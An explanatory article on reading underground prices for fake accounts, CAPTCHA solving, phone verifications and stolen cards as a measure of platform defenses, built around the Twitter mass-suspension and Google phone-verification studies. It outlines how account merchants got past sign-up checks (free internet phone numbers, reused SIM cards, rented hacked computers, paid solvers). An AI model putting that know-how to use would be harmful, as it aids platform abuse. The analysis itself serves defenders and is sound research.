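# Underground prices for stolen cards, fake accounts and jailbreaks as measures of defense

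## What an attacker's buying price can say about a defense

Criminals who abuse online services buy much of what they need from other criminals: fake accounts, phone numbers that can receive a confirmation code, stolen card numbers and, more recently, access to AI models. An attacker input price is what an attacker pays for something an attack needs. Since at least 2010, researchers have used these prices to measure the defenses behind them. If a platform makes fake accounts harder to create, they should cost more to buy. Phone verification raised the price of a thousand Google accounts from roughly $30 to $500, according to *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization*, a 2015 survey of research on the criminal economy by Thomas, Huang and colleagues.

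Prices also move for reasons unrelated to defense, and a better defense lowers the price of some goods. Most of the difficulty in interpreting prices is telling these cases apart.

### The goods

The simplest product is the bulk account, which a merchant registers with software and sells by the thousand, often without a profile picture. A phone-verified account (PVA) is registered with a phone number that received a confirmation code. Some sellers offer only the SMS verification, which is one use of a phone number to receive the code that a platform sends at sign-up. An aged account is one that the merchant registered well before selling it. It costs more because platforms trust older accounts. Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013) explain in *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* that a platform will disable a new account on weak signs of misbehavior but wants much stronger signs before disabling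 an old one, because it might belong to a real user.

Stolen payment cards differ from manufactured goods because thieves copy the numbers from shop terminals and company databases, or trick people into typing them. Websites known as carding shops then sell the numbers.

Attackers who want access to an AI model can buy an account with its developer or use a relay service, which resells access through accounts it controls (in China these are called "transfer stations"). This market overlaps with the older market for fake accounts. The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index's *Methodology*, which describes a daily record of SMS verification prices, lists OpenAI among the companies for which sellers offer verifications. Attackers can also use jailbreaks, which are inputs that get an AI model to give help its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak is a single reusable input that works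 on most harmful requests in a domain, though studies differ on how many count as "most".

### Cybercrime as a supply chain

Early spammers had to send the mail, build the shop, take the payments and ship the goods themselves. By 2015 they could buy each of these services from a specialist. Thomas and colleagues give the example of someone who sells fake designer handbags through Twitter, using accounts bought from a merchant. The merchant pays for network addresses that the platform has not blocked, for phone numbers, and for people who solve CAPTCHAs, the distorted-text puzzles that sites use to keep out software. Other suppliers provide the web hosting, the card processing and the handbags.

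Only the people who buy the handbags bring new money into this chain. The survey calls handbag sales a profit center and everything that serves them a support center. Support centers depend on what profit centers can afford to pay, so a defender who raises the price of one input enough can make the whole business unprofitable without catching the spammer. On this view, sign-up checks are "in truth financial barriers", and the price of an account shows how high the barrier is.

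The survey's authors collected prices from earlier studies and from their own investigations:

| Input | Price per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Solved CAPTCHAs | $1–2 |
| SMS verifications | $200 |
| Mobile SIM cards | $140–420 |
| Hotmail accounts | $4–30 |
| Yahoo accounts | $6–15 |
| Twitter accounts | $1–20 |
| Facebook phone-verified accounts | $80–400 |
| Google phone-verified accounts | $80–500 |

The prices in the table broadly fit the theory. Accounts that a merchant can register without a phone cost at most three cents each, and phone-verified ones cost eight cents or more. But one SMS verification cost 20 cents, while a finished Google account, including the phone check, could cost as little as eight. The figures come from different sellers and dates, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that some merchants were getting phone verifications for well below the going rate, perhaps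 by using one number for several accounts.

How much cybercrime runs through such markets is less certain. Thomas and colleagues left open whether most criminals had started buying their inputs, and *Plug and Prey?*, a later study of online anonymous markets, examined which parts of the chain specialists sell as commodities. Inputs that attackers make for themselves have no market price to record.

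### From a seller's costs to a price

Suppose that many merchants sell the same kind of account and that any of them can make more. None can charge far above cost for long, because a rival will undercut. Each attempt to register an account uses up a phone number, a solved CAPTCHA, a network address and some labor. Only some attempts succeed. If half succeed, the merchant needs two attempts on average for each account it can sell; if a quarter succeed, it needs four. So:

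price ≈ (cost per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed) + markup

Suppose each attempt to create a fake account costs $0.10 and half of all attempts succeed. Before markup, an account costs $0.20. If better detection by the platform cuts the success rate to a quarter, the price rises to $0.40.

The price would rise by the same amount if the success rate stayed at 50% and the cost of an attempt doubled, so the price alone does not show which of the two the platform achieved. The price also rises faster as the success rate gets lower. Cutting the success rate from 50% to 45% adds about two cents to the price of the account, while cutting it from 10% to 5% adds a dollar. A platform with weak defenses can therefore make real progress that barely changes the market price.

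The best early evidence on how such costs behave comes from the market for solved CAPTCHAs, which Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues studied both as customers and as hired workers in *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010). In December 2009, Microsoft introduced a puzzle on one of its sites that asked users to pick out the cats from photographs of cats and dogs. Within about five weeks, a solving service was offering answers at $4 per thousand, double its usual rate. Its workers took a median of 39 seconds to solve the new puzzle, against 17 for ordinary ones. The price rose with difficulty, much as the formula predicts, but as far as the researchers could tell, the workers' pay did not double. The increase seems to have come largely from the service's markup.

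Solving services could charge well above their costs. The operator of one told Motoyama and colleagues that about half of its revenue was profit. Listed prices ran from $1 to $20 per thousand for much the same service, partly because some sellers had tied themselves to popular spamming software whose users paid whatever the built-in service charged. But another service told its workers that it had to cut their pay because rivals were cheaper, and soon lowered the rate from $1 to $0.75 per thousand. The cost model is best read as describing where prices tend to move when buyers can shop around.

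The buying price also leaves out costs that a seller pays only once. Motoyama and colleagues considered a program that costs $10,000 to write and solves 30% of one type of CAPTCHA. Compared with human workers at $0.50 per thousand, it pays for itself only after 20 million correct answers, or more than 65 million attempts. If a site changes its puzzle before then, the program is a bad investment. For such goods, the speed of the defender's response matters as much as the difficulty of the test. Jailbreaks look more like the program than like the workers, since finding one may take weeks and copying it takes no effort.

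### Listed price and effective price

A working item often costs more than the advertised price. The effective price is the listed price divided by the share of purchased items that work. Motoyama and colleagues computed this figure and called it the "adjusted price". If a service charges $2 per thousand answers and 70% arrive correct and in time, the buyer pays $2 ÷ 0.70, or $2.86, per thousand useful answers. This correction can change which seller is cheapest. For a customer who needed answers within eight seconds, the most expensive service in their study was a better buy than a competitor that charged $2, because so many of the competitor's answers came too late.

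The success rate here is a different one from that in the cost formula. In the formula it is the merchant's, at the moment of registration, and here it is the buyer's, after the sale. A defense that blocks registrations raises the merchant's costs and so should show up in the listing. A defense that finds and suspends finished accounts may leave the listing alone. If the $0.20 account of the example keeps its listed price while the platform suspends three out of four before anyone uses them, the effective price is $0.80, and a researcher who only copies down advertisements will conclude that nothing happened. (Replacement guarantees complicate this. Some of the Twitter merchants in *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* offered 48 hours of support, which shifts part of the loss back to the seller.)

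What a buyer spends over time also depends on how long the item lasts. A CAPTCHA answer works only once, while a hijacked account works until its owner recovers it. In a 2015 survey, Thomas and colleagues therefore proposed tracking availability and durability alongside price. If an account costs the same as last year but lasts a day instead of a month, a spammer who needs one every day pays far more.

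### Other reasons for a price to move

In 2007, advertisements for CAPTCHA-solving work commonly offered as much as $10 per thousand. A typical offer was $1.50 by mid-2008, $1 by mid-2009 and $0.75 in 2010. Motoyama and colleagues attribute the fall to recruiters who moved from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam in search of cheaper labor. No general method for solving CAPTCHAs by software had appeared in those years, so the puzzles still worked as their designers intended. The price was an accurate measure of what attackers had to pay, which had fallen to a small fraction of its earlier level, but a poor measure of the sites' engineering.

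Demand is the other rival explanation. The cost model assumes that sellers can always make more, but over a few hours or weeks they often cannot. At a busy time of day, Motoyama and colleagues offered one solving service its base rate of $2 per thousand puzzles and got eight answers a second. A few minutes later they offered $5 and got eighteen. The puzzles had not changed, but other customers were competing for the same workers. *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (University of Cambridge, 2025) reports that verifications for two messaging apps became more expensive before national elections, which the university's researchers also attribute to demand.

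The price of accounts can rise because more people want them or because a defense has become stronger. Sales help to separate the two causes, since they rise with demand and fall when a defense improves. Researchers rarely see sales, so they use stock, the number of items a seller lists as available at a given time. Stock is a rougher guide because a rush of buyers also reduces it at first. But if costs haven't changed, the higher price gives merchants a reason to make more accounts and stock should recover, so price and stock rising together point to demand. After a real improvement in defense, each new account costs more to make, so stock should drop and stay low as the price rises.

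Tracking stock as well as price also shows when a product is no longer for sale and so has no price. Motoyama and colleagues heard that Gmail accounts, which had typically sold for $8 per thousand, became hard to find at any price once Google began requiring text-message checks for suspicious sign-ups. That is about the best result a defense can have, but it would appear in a series of prices only as a gap.

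Price and stock together can show whether supply or demand changed, but not why supply changed. A better defense and more expensive SIM cards both raise costs and reduce stock, so telling them apart requires a comparison with other platforms. A rise in the cost of phone numbers should raise account prices on every service that requires them, while a change at one company should affect only that company's prices. The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index makes such comparisons possible by collecting both price and stock for hundreds of platforms. It lists a service's popularity, the country and current demand as drivers of price, but not the strength of the platform's defenses, although one of its stated aims is to find out which platforms resist manipulation best.

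### Why use prices at all

Many things besides a defense can affect an attacker's buying price, so the main reason to use it as a metric is that the alternatives are weak. Platforms publish their own figures on abuse. By 2015, Facebook had estimated that abusive accounts made up 1.5% of its users, and Twitter had estimated 5%. Outsiders cannot easily check these figures, which depend on what the company can find and what it chooses to count. The company has no comparable control over the prices that underground merchants charge.

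A price can also show how much a defense hinders attackers, even when it doesn't stop them. In 2010, CAPTCHAs could not stop automated sign-ups, because anyone could buy solutions. Motoyama and colleagues compared the price of those solutions with what an attacker stood to gain, using an estimate that one spam message for pharmaceuticals brought in about $0.00001. At $1 per thousand CAPTCHAs, a spammer had to send about 100 messages from a new email account to recover the cost of solving its CAPTCHA. If the provider can shut the account down before the hundredth message, the spammer loses money.

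Prices reflect even attacks the defender has not noticed, which is their most attractive property and the hardest to get from any internal statistic. A merchant who finds a cheaper way to register accounts can lower the price, and competitors who learn the method have to follow, even if the platform has detected none of the accounts. Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues therefore recommend pricing as "an early warning of failing defenses" in *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse* (2014). Their recommendation followed a 30–40% fall in the price of Google's phone-verified accounts, which lasted until the company acted against the phone carriers its abusers relied on.

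All of this assumes that the advertised prices are real, and the 2015 survey warns that they may often not be. Many underground shops are scams or charge absurd amounts. Some sellers have offered stolen cards for far less than the balance supposedly available on them, which raises the question of why they did not spend the money themselves. Careful criminals may also avoid open forums, leaving researchers with only the prices that careless ones pay. Researchers can detect fraud by buying and testing samples, at some expense, but they cannot test what is sold by sellers they never find.

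Whether a price measures a defense has to be shown case by case. At a minimum, the price should have moved when the defense changed, and in a direction that could have been predicted beforehand. That direction depends on the good. Merchants make fake accounts, so a better defense raises the cost of making them. A stolen card is worth what a thief can still spend with it, so its price may fall when a bank blocks fraud faster. The evidence also has to rule out other causes, such as wages, SIM cards, an election or a flood of newly stolen data. The dollar scores that testers now calculate for AI models avoid some of these problems because no market sets them, but for the same reason they do not record what any attacker has paid.

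## Bulk and aged Twitter accounts, 2012–2013

Between June 2012 and April 2013, Thomas and colleagues bought about 121,000 fake Twitter accounts from 27 merchants for *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*. Twitter had agreed to the purchases, and its records showed the researchers how the merchants had registered each account and whether the company later suspended it. The researchers could therefore compare the price of fake accounts with the performance of Twitter's defenses against them.

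### The purchases

Ten of the merchants ran their own web shops, five advertised on forums for spammers, and twelve sold through the freelance sites Fiverr and Freelancer. The researchers placed a test order with each, then tried to buy from the more important ones every two weeks, usually 1,000 accounts at a time. Merchants filled 140 of the 144 orders, most of them within a day. The researchers spent more than $5,000 in total, according to Krebs on Security (2013), a news site that interviewed them.

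Accounts sold for $10 to $200 per thousand, with a median of $40, or four cents each. Individual merchants rarely raised their prices, and never by more than three cents. Thomas and colleagues took the steady prices and quick delivery to mean that Twitter was putting little pressure on the merchants. Twitter's suspension record fits that reading, since it eventually suspended only 8% of the purchased accounts that stayed dormant.

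### Paying criminals for data

Buying from these merchants gives them money and may prompt them to register accounts that would not otherwise exist. Thomas and colleagues therefore got Twitter's permission before buying, and they studied no other platform because no other company gave permission. They never logged in to the accounts, posted from them or used them to follow anyone. Twitter checked that the passwords worked. Anyone who needed to see personal data, such as network addresses, had to work at Twitter's offices. The team dealt only with merchants who advertised publicly and collected no personal information about them.

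Motoyama and colleagues had no single company to ask when they studied CAPTCHA-solving services, since the puzzles came from dozens of sites. They judged that the value of understanding the market outweighed the harm of their small payments, because they never used the answers on any site. Working as hired solvers was harder to defend, because customers would use those answers to get past real sites' checks. So they acted as paying customers and sent each puzzle they received back to the same service. The service's regular workers then solved it, as they would have anyway, and the only effect was to add a little money to the system.

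Working with Twitter also limited what the study's researchers could publish. One of them was a Twitter employee at the time, and they cited operational reasons for saying only that they had found "several million" fake accounts. Outsiders therefore cannot check that part of the work.

Eight merchants tried to sell the researchers a total of 3,317 duplicates as new accounts, and one tried to sell the same 1,000 accounts three times. Because the researchers had left the passwords unchanged, they could see that someone else later logged in to 10% of their accounts. About 6% went on to post or follow people, presumably for a second buyer. The most expensive merchant in the study, who charged 20 cents an account, resold 97% of the accounts the researchers had bought from them.

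### Cheap and expensive accounts

The clearest price difference was for email confirmation, in which a new user clicks a link sent to the address given at sign-up. Accounts without a confirmed address cost $30 per thousand on average and accounts with one cost $47, or 56% more. (The RCMP's *Fake users reap real gains*, an article about the study in the Canadian police force's magazine, gives the difference as 20%.) Thomas and colleagues credit the whole 56% to the confirmation step, which may overstate its effect. An email address cost the merchants about half a cent, which explains only a third of the gap. Handling the confirmation messages explains some of the rest, but the averages compare different merchants, and those who skipped the step may have been cheaper for other reasons.

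Fewer than half of the accounts came with the login for their email address. Some merchants kept the addresses and sold them again as "second-hand", at a 20% discount. Thomas and colleagues therefore suggested that Twitter ask suspicious accounts to confirm their email a second time. A buyer without the login would fail this check, and a merchant who started including the login would lose the income from reselling the address.

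Prices also varied by where merchants sold. The most common price on Fiverr, where many orders were for fewer than 100 accounts, was seven cents per account, while web shops typically charged about four. By the end of the study, Twitter had suspended 57% of the Fiverr accounts and 5% of those from web shops. At these prices, each account that was not suspended effectively cost about 16 cents on Fiverr and a little over four cents from a web shop.

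Some sellers offered bare accounts with no picture, and others offered aged accounts with their own biographies. The study gives no separate price for profile detail. Merchants had held their accounts for a median of 31 days before selling them. The seller with the oldest accounts, at a median of 323 days, charged four cents, while two sellers whose accounts were less than a day old charged between one and three cents. This is consistent with buyers paying for age, but three sellers are too few to establish this.

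The researchers told Krebs on Security that older accounts were hardly more likely than newer ones to survive after purchase. This does not show that buyers of older accounts wasted their money, because age is supposed to protect an account once its owner starts misusing it, and the researchers had promised not to misuse theirs.

### What the merchants paid for

Merchants needed network addresses, email addresses and sometimes solved CAPTCHAs to register accounts in bulk. Twitter limited how many accounts could come from one network address, so the merchants spread their registrations over addresses in 164 countries. Thomas and colleagues believed that most of these addresses belonged to hacked computers that the merchants owned or rented.

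To estimate how many addresses a merchant controlled, the researchers borrowed a method that biologists use to count fish. A biologist catches some fish, marks them, puts them back and catches a second batch. If many fish in the second batch have marks, the lake is small. Here the fish were the addresses behind accounts that one merchant had registered within 24 hours. The researchers split the accounts into an earlier and a later half and counted the addresses that appeared in both:

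estimated total = (addresses in first half + 1) × (addresses in second half + 1) ÷ (addresses in both + 1) − 1

With 500 addresses in each half and 11 in both, the estimate is about 20,900. The largest merchant had an estimated total of roughly 21,800 addresses on a single day, and the tenth largest had 4,400. A defense that blocks addresses one at a time would have to work very quickly to exhaust supplies of that size.

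Of the purchased Twitter accounts, 60% were confirmed with Hotmail addresses, and far fewer with addresses from Yahoo or the Russian provider mail.ru. Email providers that made sign-up easy lowered the cost of creating a fake Twitter account, so the price of one depended partly on other companies' defenses.

CAPTCHAs were only a limited obstacle to the merchants. Twitter asked for one only when several registrations came from the same address, and merchants had solved one for just 35% of the accounts. Their attempts failed 92% of the time. Motoyama and colleagues had found that human solving services got 86–89% of puzzles right, with one exception, and that a program written for a single type of puzzle got 18–30% right. The merchants' 8% success rate suggests that most of them used poor software, although Thomas and colleagues could not explain why the rate was so low. Merchants lost little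 when an attempt failed, so they could keep trying.

The account sellers could also have afforded more accurate CAPTCHA solving. Human solvers charged as little as $1 per thousand answers, and more expensive services were not reliably more accurate. In tests by Motoyama and colleagues, a $2 service got about 10% of CAPTCHAs wrong and a $20 service about 11%, though the $20 service was almost twice as fast.

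These prices allow a rough estimate of what a thousand accounts with confirmed email addresses cost to make. It uses the RCMP article's prices for email and hacked computers, and the cheaper human services for CAPTCHAs:

| Input | Price per 1,000 | Cost per 1,000 Twitter accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | $4–6 | $4–6 |
| Hacked computers, each used once | $6–10 | $6–10 |
| CAPTCHA answers, for 35% of accounts | $1–2 | $0.35–0.70 |

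The total is between $10 and $17 per thousand accounts, less than half of the $40 that the median merchant charged. The rest had to cover software, labor, failed registrations and profit. The estimate could be far off, because the prices come from different years and a merchant who used each computer several times would have paid less. But it suggests that Twitter's CAPTCHA added less than a dollar to the price per thousand, while email confirmation and limits on network addresses each added several dollars.

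### From 121,000 accounts to several million

Thomas and colleagues also used the accounts they bought to find others made by the same merchants. Each merchant's software generated names from a template, such as a first name, a surname and a digit. The researchers wrote a program that worked out the templates from the purchased accounts and searched for matches among all accounts registered in the previous year. Many real users also had names that fit, so the program checked for signs of automation, including how fast the user had filled in the sign-up form. It recognized 95% of the purchased accounts. When the researchers examined a sample of 4,800 matches by hand, almost none belonged to real users.

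The several million matches imply that in a typical month these merchants registered 10–20% of all the accounts that Twitter later suspended for spam, and at the peak 60%. The researchers estimated the merchants' revenue at $127,000 to $459,000 over a year by multiplying the number of accounts that had evidently been sold by the lowest and highest prices their sellers charged. Programs that advertised medicines through spam had earned $12 million to $92 million. Accounts were a minor expense for such customers, who could probably have paid several times more without giving up.

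The median price of four cents counts every merchant equally, however many accounts each one sold. But 58% of the accounts that the search detected matched the patterns of a single web shop, which charged between one and three cents. The 58% is uncertain because merchants' patterns overlapped, as several merchants seem to have used the same software or resold each other's stock. Still, the typical account probably sold for less than four cents, close to the estimated cost of making it, as the cost model predicts. Averaging advertised prices without knowing sales can therefore overstate how expensive an attack is.

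### The mass suspension

Twitter then suspended all the accounts the program had found, first in batches of ten thousand, then a hundred thousand, then the rest. The researchers estimated that this removed 95% of the fake accounts the 27 merchants had registered, including those already sold. Only 0.08% of the suspended accounts asked for reinstatement, and most of those requests were fraudulent.

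The researchers immediately placed 16 new orders with the ten merchants they believed had the largest stocks. They received 14,067 accounts, but Twitter had already suspended 90% of them. When the researchers asked for replacements, one merchant replied that "All of the stock got suspended" and that every other seller had the same problem. A large web shop announced that it had temporarily stopped selling Twitter accounts. Two weeks later the researchers bought another 6,879 accounts, and 54% were already suspended when they arrived.

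Throughout all this, Thomas and colleagues saw no appreciable rise in prices and no delay in delivery. The effective price behaved very differently:

| Time of purchase | Share suspended | Effective price of a $0.04 account |
|---|---|---|
| Before the mass suspension | 8% | $0.04 |
| Immediately after | 90% | $0.40 |
| Two weeks later | 54% | $0.09 |

The rows are not perfectly comparable, because the first counts accounts that Twitter suspended at any time before the end of the study, while the other two count accounts that were useless on delivery. The later purchases also came from merchants with large stocks, who had the most accounts to lose. But neither difference is nearly large enough to explain a tenfold increase. The intervention severely hurt anyone who bought accounts that week, and advertised prices did not reflect this.

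Delivery times did not reveal the change either, because merchants still had plenty of accounts to send, even though most no longer worked. Listed stock would also have misled an outsider who recorded it, unless the merchants had first removed the dead accounts. Only buying accounts and checking each one revealed the change.

Merchants probably did not charge more because the mass suspension destroyed their stock without raising the cost of replacing it. Thomas and colleagues note in their 2015 survey that Twitter made no changes to prevent new fake registrations, so a merchant could replace lost accounts for the same few cents as before. A shortage might still have pushed prices up for a few days, but merchants could sell dead accounts to customers who did not yet know about the suspensions. On this reading, the listed price correctly reflected that registering a fake account was as easy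 as it had been a month earlier. The effective price reflected the damage from the suspension, and its fall from 40 cents to 9 showed how quickly that damage was wearing off.

To keep the effective price high, Twitter would have had to make registration more expensive or keep catching new accounts as they appeared. The company was working on the second. Vern Paxson, who co-wrote the study, told Krebs on Security that the detection patterns stopped matching as soon as merchants made slight changes, and that updating them meant continuing to buy accounts, which was "a lot of work". Tracking the effective price also means continuing to buy samples, whereas collecting listings every day with a program costs almost nothing.

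### Paying for age and paying for an audience

Many of the social media accounts now on sale come with followers, unlike the empty accounts of 2012. Beluri, Stivala and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts*, collected 38,253 listings from 11 public marketplaces between February and June 2024. The median asking price was $14 for a Facebook account, $17 for X (formerly Twitter), $298 for Instagram, $755 for TikTok and $759 for YouTube. Among listings that gave a follower count, the median was about 3,000 on X and between 20,000 and 27,000 on Instagram, TikTok and YouTube.

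A buyer may pay more for an established account because the platform may treat it more leniently than a new one, or because it has followers who will see what the buyer posts. Only the first reason has to do with defenses. If a platform stopped trusting old accounts, the premium for leniency would disappear, but a channel with a million subscribers would still be valuable.

YouTube provides the best evidence that the audience itself is worth money. *Chameleon Channels* (Cuevas, Horta Ribeiro and Christin, 2025) followed channels offered on one large marketplace, which recorded more than $1 million in sales of social media accounts over six months. Buyers often gave a channel a new name and subject but kept its subscribers, an audience that a spammer with an empty account, however old, would have had to build. For example, a channel of entertaining facts with 1.19 million subscribers became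 a political news channel. Over half of the sold channels later covered subjects that YouTube's rules regulate, such as finance and politics, and on the whole they gained subscribers after the change.

The 2024 prices do not seem to follow enforcement either. Beluri and colleagues checked 11,457 advertised accounts whose listings linked to a profile and found that 19.7% were gone. The share was 48% on TikTok and 5% on YouTube, yet median prices on the two platforms differed by only $4. They treat the missing accounts as ones the platforms had acted against, and their summary calls all 11,457 "identified fraudulent accounts". Both descriptions are too strong. The 11,457 are simply the advertised accounts with a visible link, and owners had probably deleted or renamed some of the missing ones, since a buyer who wants a new identity would rename the account. The 19.7% is therefore better read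 as an upper limit on the share the platforms had removed.

Beluri and colleagues bought nothing and contacted no sellers, so they avoided the ethical problems of the Twitter study but could not tell which offers were real. A few very expensive listings distort their totals. The 345 accounts with asking prices above $20,000 made up $38 million of the $64 million in advertised value, and nobody knows whether any of them sold.

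To isolate the price of age, one would want the same seller to offer new and old accounts on the same platform, with no difference in followers. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026), a survey of account sellers by a security company, includes a shop that comes close. It advertised new X accounts at $9 and old ones at $20, or $40 and $95 for five. The company attributes the difference to age, which helps accounts get past the checks that platforms apply to new users. The shop did not define "old", however, and its older accounts may also have had followers. (The $9 is over 200 times the median of 2012–2013, but this shop sells accounts singly or in fives, so its price says little about the bulk market.)

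Even a premium that reflected only age would be hard to interpret, because merchants lose little by waiting if the platform leaves dormant accounts alone. At the 8% loss that Thomas and colleagues observed, a merchant who sets aside 100 new accounts ends up with 92 old ones and needs to charge only about 9% more for each to break even. Losses alone would justify a rise from $9 to $20 only if the platform removed 55% of the accounts while they aged. So a large premium for age could mean that X has become good at finding dormant fakes. It could also mean that old accounts have become more useful to spammers because X is stricter with new ones, or that the shop has few competitors.

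## Google's phone-verified accounts, 2013–2014

*Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues, 2014) studied the market for Google accounts for ten months. Advertised prices fell by 30–40% as merchants turned to free phone numbers, then recovered after Google restricted those numbers in January 2014. By contrast, when Twitter suspended millions of fake accounts, merchants kept advertising them at the old price. The Google study is the clearest before-and-after test of whether the price attackers pay follows the strength of a defense.

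### What the researchers collected

The team identified 14 merchants who sold phone-verified Google accounts, recorded their advertised prices and bought 4,695 accounts. It bought 2,217 from seven merchants before Google's intervention and the other 2,478 in April 2014. The earlier purchases cost $85 to $500 per thousand accounts and arrived in a day or two. Every account worked on arrival, but Google had disabled 68% of them within a month.

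Google also supplied records of 300,000 other phone-verified accounts. The abstract on Google's research site describes these as a random sample, but a second version of the abstract and the conference slides by Thomas and colleagues specify that the sample came from accounts Google had disabled for abuse. It therefore left out every fake account that Google had missed. The purchased accounts provided a check on this because the researchers chose them without knowing which ones Google would catch. After comparing the two sets, the researchers concluded that the larger sample was representative.

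For each account, the researchers could see the phone number's carrier and country, the location of the network address used at sign-up, and any attempts to solve a CAPTCHA.

### Why a phone number was supposed to be expensive

Google's other sign-up checks cost merchants very little. Human solvers charged $0.70 per thousand CAPTCHAs, and merchants could get 15,000 to 30,000 network addresses for $250 a month. Google showed a CAPTCHA in 56% of the registrations, and 96% of the answers were correct, which suggests that merchants were paying people to solve them. The Twitter merchants had answered only 8% correctly. The Google merchants also registered fewer than 20 accounts per network address. At these rates, CAPTCHAs and addresses added about a dollar to the cost of a thousand accounts.

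Phone verification was meant to be a much higher barrier. Each number could verify only a few accounts before the merchant needed another. Software could not normally produce more numbers, because each came with a SIM card that someone had to buy from a carrier and put in a device.

SIM cards cost $140–420 per thousand. If each card verified five accounts, the phone check added $28–84 to the cost of a thousand accounts, far more than all other costs combined. Market prices reflected this difference, with Yahoo and Mail.ru accounts selling for $5–8 per thousand and phone-verified Google accounts for 10 to 100 times as much.

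Fewer than 30% of the phone numbers in the study were unique. This reuse also explains how a phone-verified Google account could sell for eight cents when a single SMS verification cost about 20 cents.

Merchants could also look for numbers wherever they were cheapest. The United States supplied 27% of the numbers behind the disabled accounts, India 22% and Indonesia 12%. Apart from the American internet numbers, the numbers tended to come from the same countries as paid CAPTCHA solvers. Merchants typically had access to a number for less than an hour, compared with a month for ordinary users. Thomas and colleagues suspected that the short-lived Indian and Indonesian numbers belonged to "human verification farms", where people are paid to receive codes. The amount an attacker pays to pass a phone check therefore depends on the cheapest country whose numbers the platform accepts, even if most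 of its real users live somewhere more expensive.

### Free numbers

Internet telephony (VOIP) lets people call and receive texts without a SIM card. Some American services gave a free number to anyone who solved a CAPTCHA. By combining free services, merchants could get five numbers for one solved CAPTCHA and register five accounts with each, for a total of 25. According to the slides, this method was defunct.

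The effect on costs was dramatic:

| Source of the phone number | Phone cost per 1,000 Google accounts |
|---|---|
| SIM card, one account each | $140–420 |
| SIM card, five accounts each | $28–84 |
| Free internet number, 25 accounts per CAPTCHA | about $0.03 |

The phone check still worked as designed, but it had been expensive to pass only because phone numbers were expensive. Merchants could now get a number for the price of solving a CAPTCHA.

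Between October and January, this method accounted for 60–80% of the phone-verified accounts that Google disabled. Over the whole sample, internet numbers accounted for 24%. Most of them came from Bandwidth, an American carrier that supplies numbers to many telephone apps. Bandwidth supplied 20% of the numbers in the sample of disabled accounts but 80% of those in the researchers' earlier purchases. The sample may cover a longer period, which would explain some of the gap, but the gap is large enough to cast some doubt on the claim that the sample represented what merchants were selling.

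### The fall and the recovery

As the free numbers spread, the price of Google accounts fell by 30–40%. The abstract calls the drop "market-wide", but according to the slides, prices above $150 per thousand remained stable.

In January, Google introduced three restrictions:

- It blocked internet numbers that people could get by solving a CAPTCHA.
- It limited all other internet numbers it knew of to one account each.
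- It applied the same limit to some Indian and Indonesian carriers.

Google had to be selective about blocking carriers because real customers used them too. Of the accounts registered with Bandwidth numbers, 41% were legitimate. The figure was 98% for most of the Indian carriers on the researchers' list, so banning those carriers completely would have turned away 49 real users for every abusive account it stopped. Google also could not concentrate on a few carriers, because merchants used more than 1,000 and the ten most abused supplied only half of the abusive accounts.

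Prices then returned to their level before merchants adopted the free numbers. When the researchers bought their second set of accounts in April, Bandwidth's share had fallen from 80% to 12%. Some accounts used internet telephone services the researchers had not seen before. Merchants were also registering as many accounts on each number as Google allowed, which suggests numbers had become scarce again.

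Prices did not rise above their old level, even though Google's rules were now stricter. The limit on accounts per SIM card covered only some carriers, and merchants could switch to others. If every SIM card had been good for only one account, the cards alone would have cost at least $140 per thousand accounts, more than the cheapest merchants had charged for finished accounts.

### Did the free numbers cause the fall?

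The abstract reports only that the free numbers and the short-lived Indian and Indonesian ones, taken together, correlate with the lower price. A year later, Thomas and Bursztein (2015) made a causal claim in *New research*, a post on Google's security blog, writing that the company had been able to make its accounts "30–40% more expensive on the black market".

That figure is hard to reconcile with a full recovery, because a price that falls from $100 to $60–70 per thousand accounts has to rise by 43–67% to get back to $100. The blog post may have reused the percentage for the fall. In any case, a return to the old price means that Google repaired a defense that had failed, not that accounts became more expensive than they were before the price fell.

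There are good reasons to believe the causal claim. The price fell when merchants gained access to free numbers and rose when they lost it. The size of the fall is also plausible. For accounts that had cost $100–150 per thousand, a fall of 30–40% is $30–60, and by the estimate above, a merchant saved $28–84 by replacing SIM cards with free numbers. The purchased accounts also show that merchants used these numbers in bulk and largely stopped after January.

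Prices might instead have fallen because demand dropped in the autumn, then recovered because it revived in the new year. The advertised prices that the researchers tracked cannot rule this out. A price war among merchants could also have caused the fall. But under either explanation, it would be a coincidence that demand revived, or the price war ended, at about the time Google acted.

A sudden shortage is a less likely explanation for the recovery in prices. Google was disabling accounts throughout the study, and a wave of losses in January could have pushed prices up. But when Twitter suspended accounts en masse, the merchants selling them lost most of their stock and did not raise their advertised prices.

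The accounts may also have become cheaper because they became worse. Thomas and colleagues found that price reflected quality once they took into account how many of each merchant's accounts Google disabled. If Google disabled accounts with free numbers more often, merchants may have had to offer a discount. Suppose that accounts used to sell for $100 per thousand and half of them (an invented figure) survived for a month. Each surviving account would have cost the buyer 20 cents. If the survival rate then fell to 32%, the average in the earlier purchases, and the listed price fell to $65, each surviving account would still have cost about 20 cents. The lower listed price would not have helped a buyer who needed accounts to last, so it does not prove that attacks became cheaper.

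Even if Google's action caused the recovery, it is unclear which part did, because the company restricted free internet numbers, other internet numbers and certain Indian and Indonesian carriers in the same month. The limits on free numbers probably mattered most, because so many accounts depended on them, but the limits on Indian and Indonesian numbers would also have raised merchants' costs.

A comparison with another platform would have made the case much stronger. If prices for phone-verified accounts had stayed low after January on a platform that had not changed its rules, while Google's prices recovered, demand and general changes in the cost of phone numbers would be much less plausible as causes of the recovery.

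Free phone numbers are still the best explanation, because they account for the fall and recovery in prices and the change in the purchased accounts. But this is one episode in one market, and the 14 merchants are not 14 independent tests, since they competed with each other and could use the same free services. The study supports the claim that a large change in the cost of passing a check can move the market price, but it cannot show how often prices fall when no defense has failed, or how often a defense fails without changing the price.

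### Price as an early warning

The price of accounts can give the early warning that Thomas and colleagues hoped for only if it moves before the company notices the problem another way. It is not clear that this happened at Google. From October, three months before Google imposed the restrictions, most of the phone-verified accounts it disabled had free numbers. Counting the disabled accounts by carrier could have revealed the problem without any market data. The price would be more useful against a method whose accounts Google was failing to catch.

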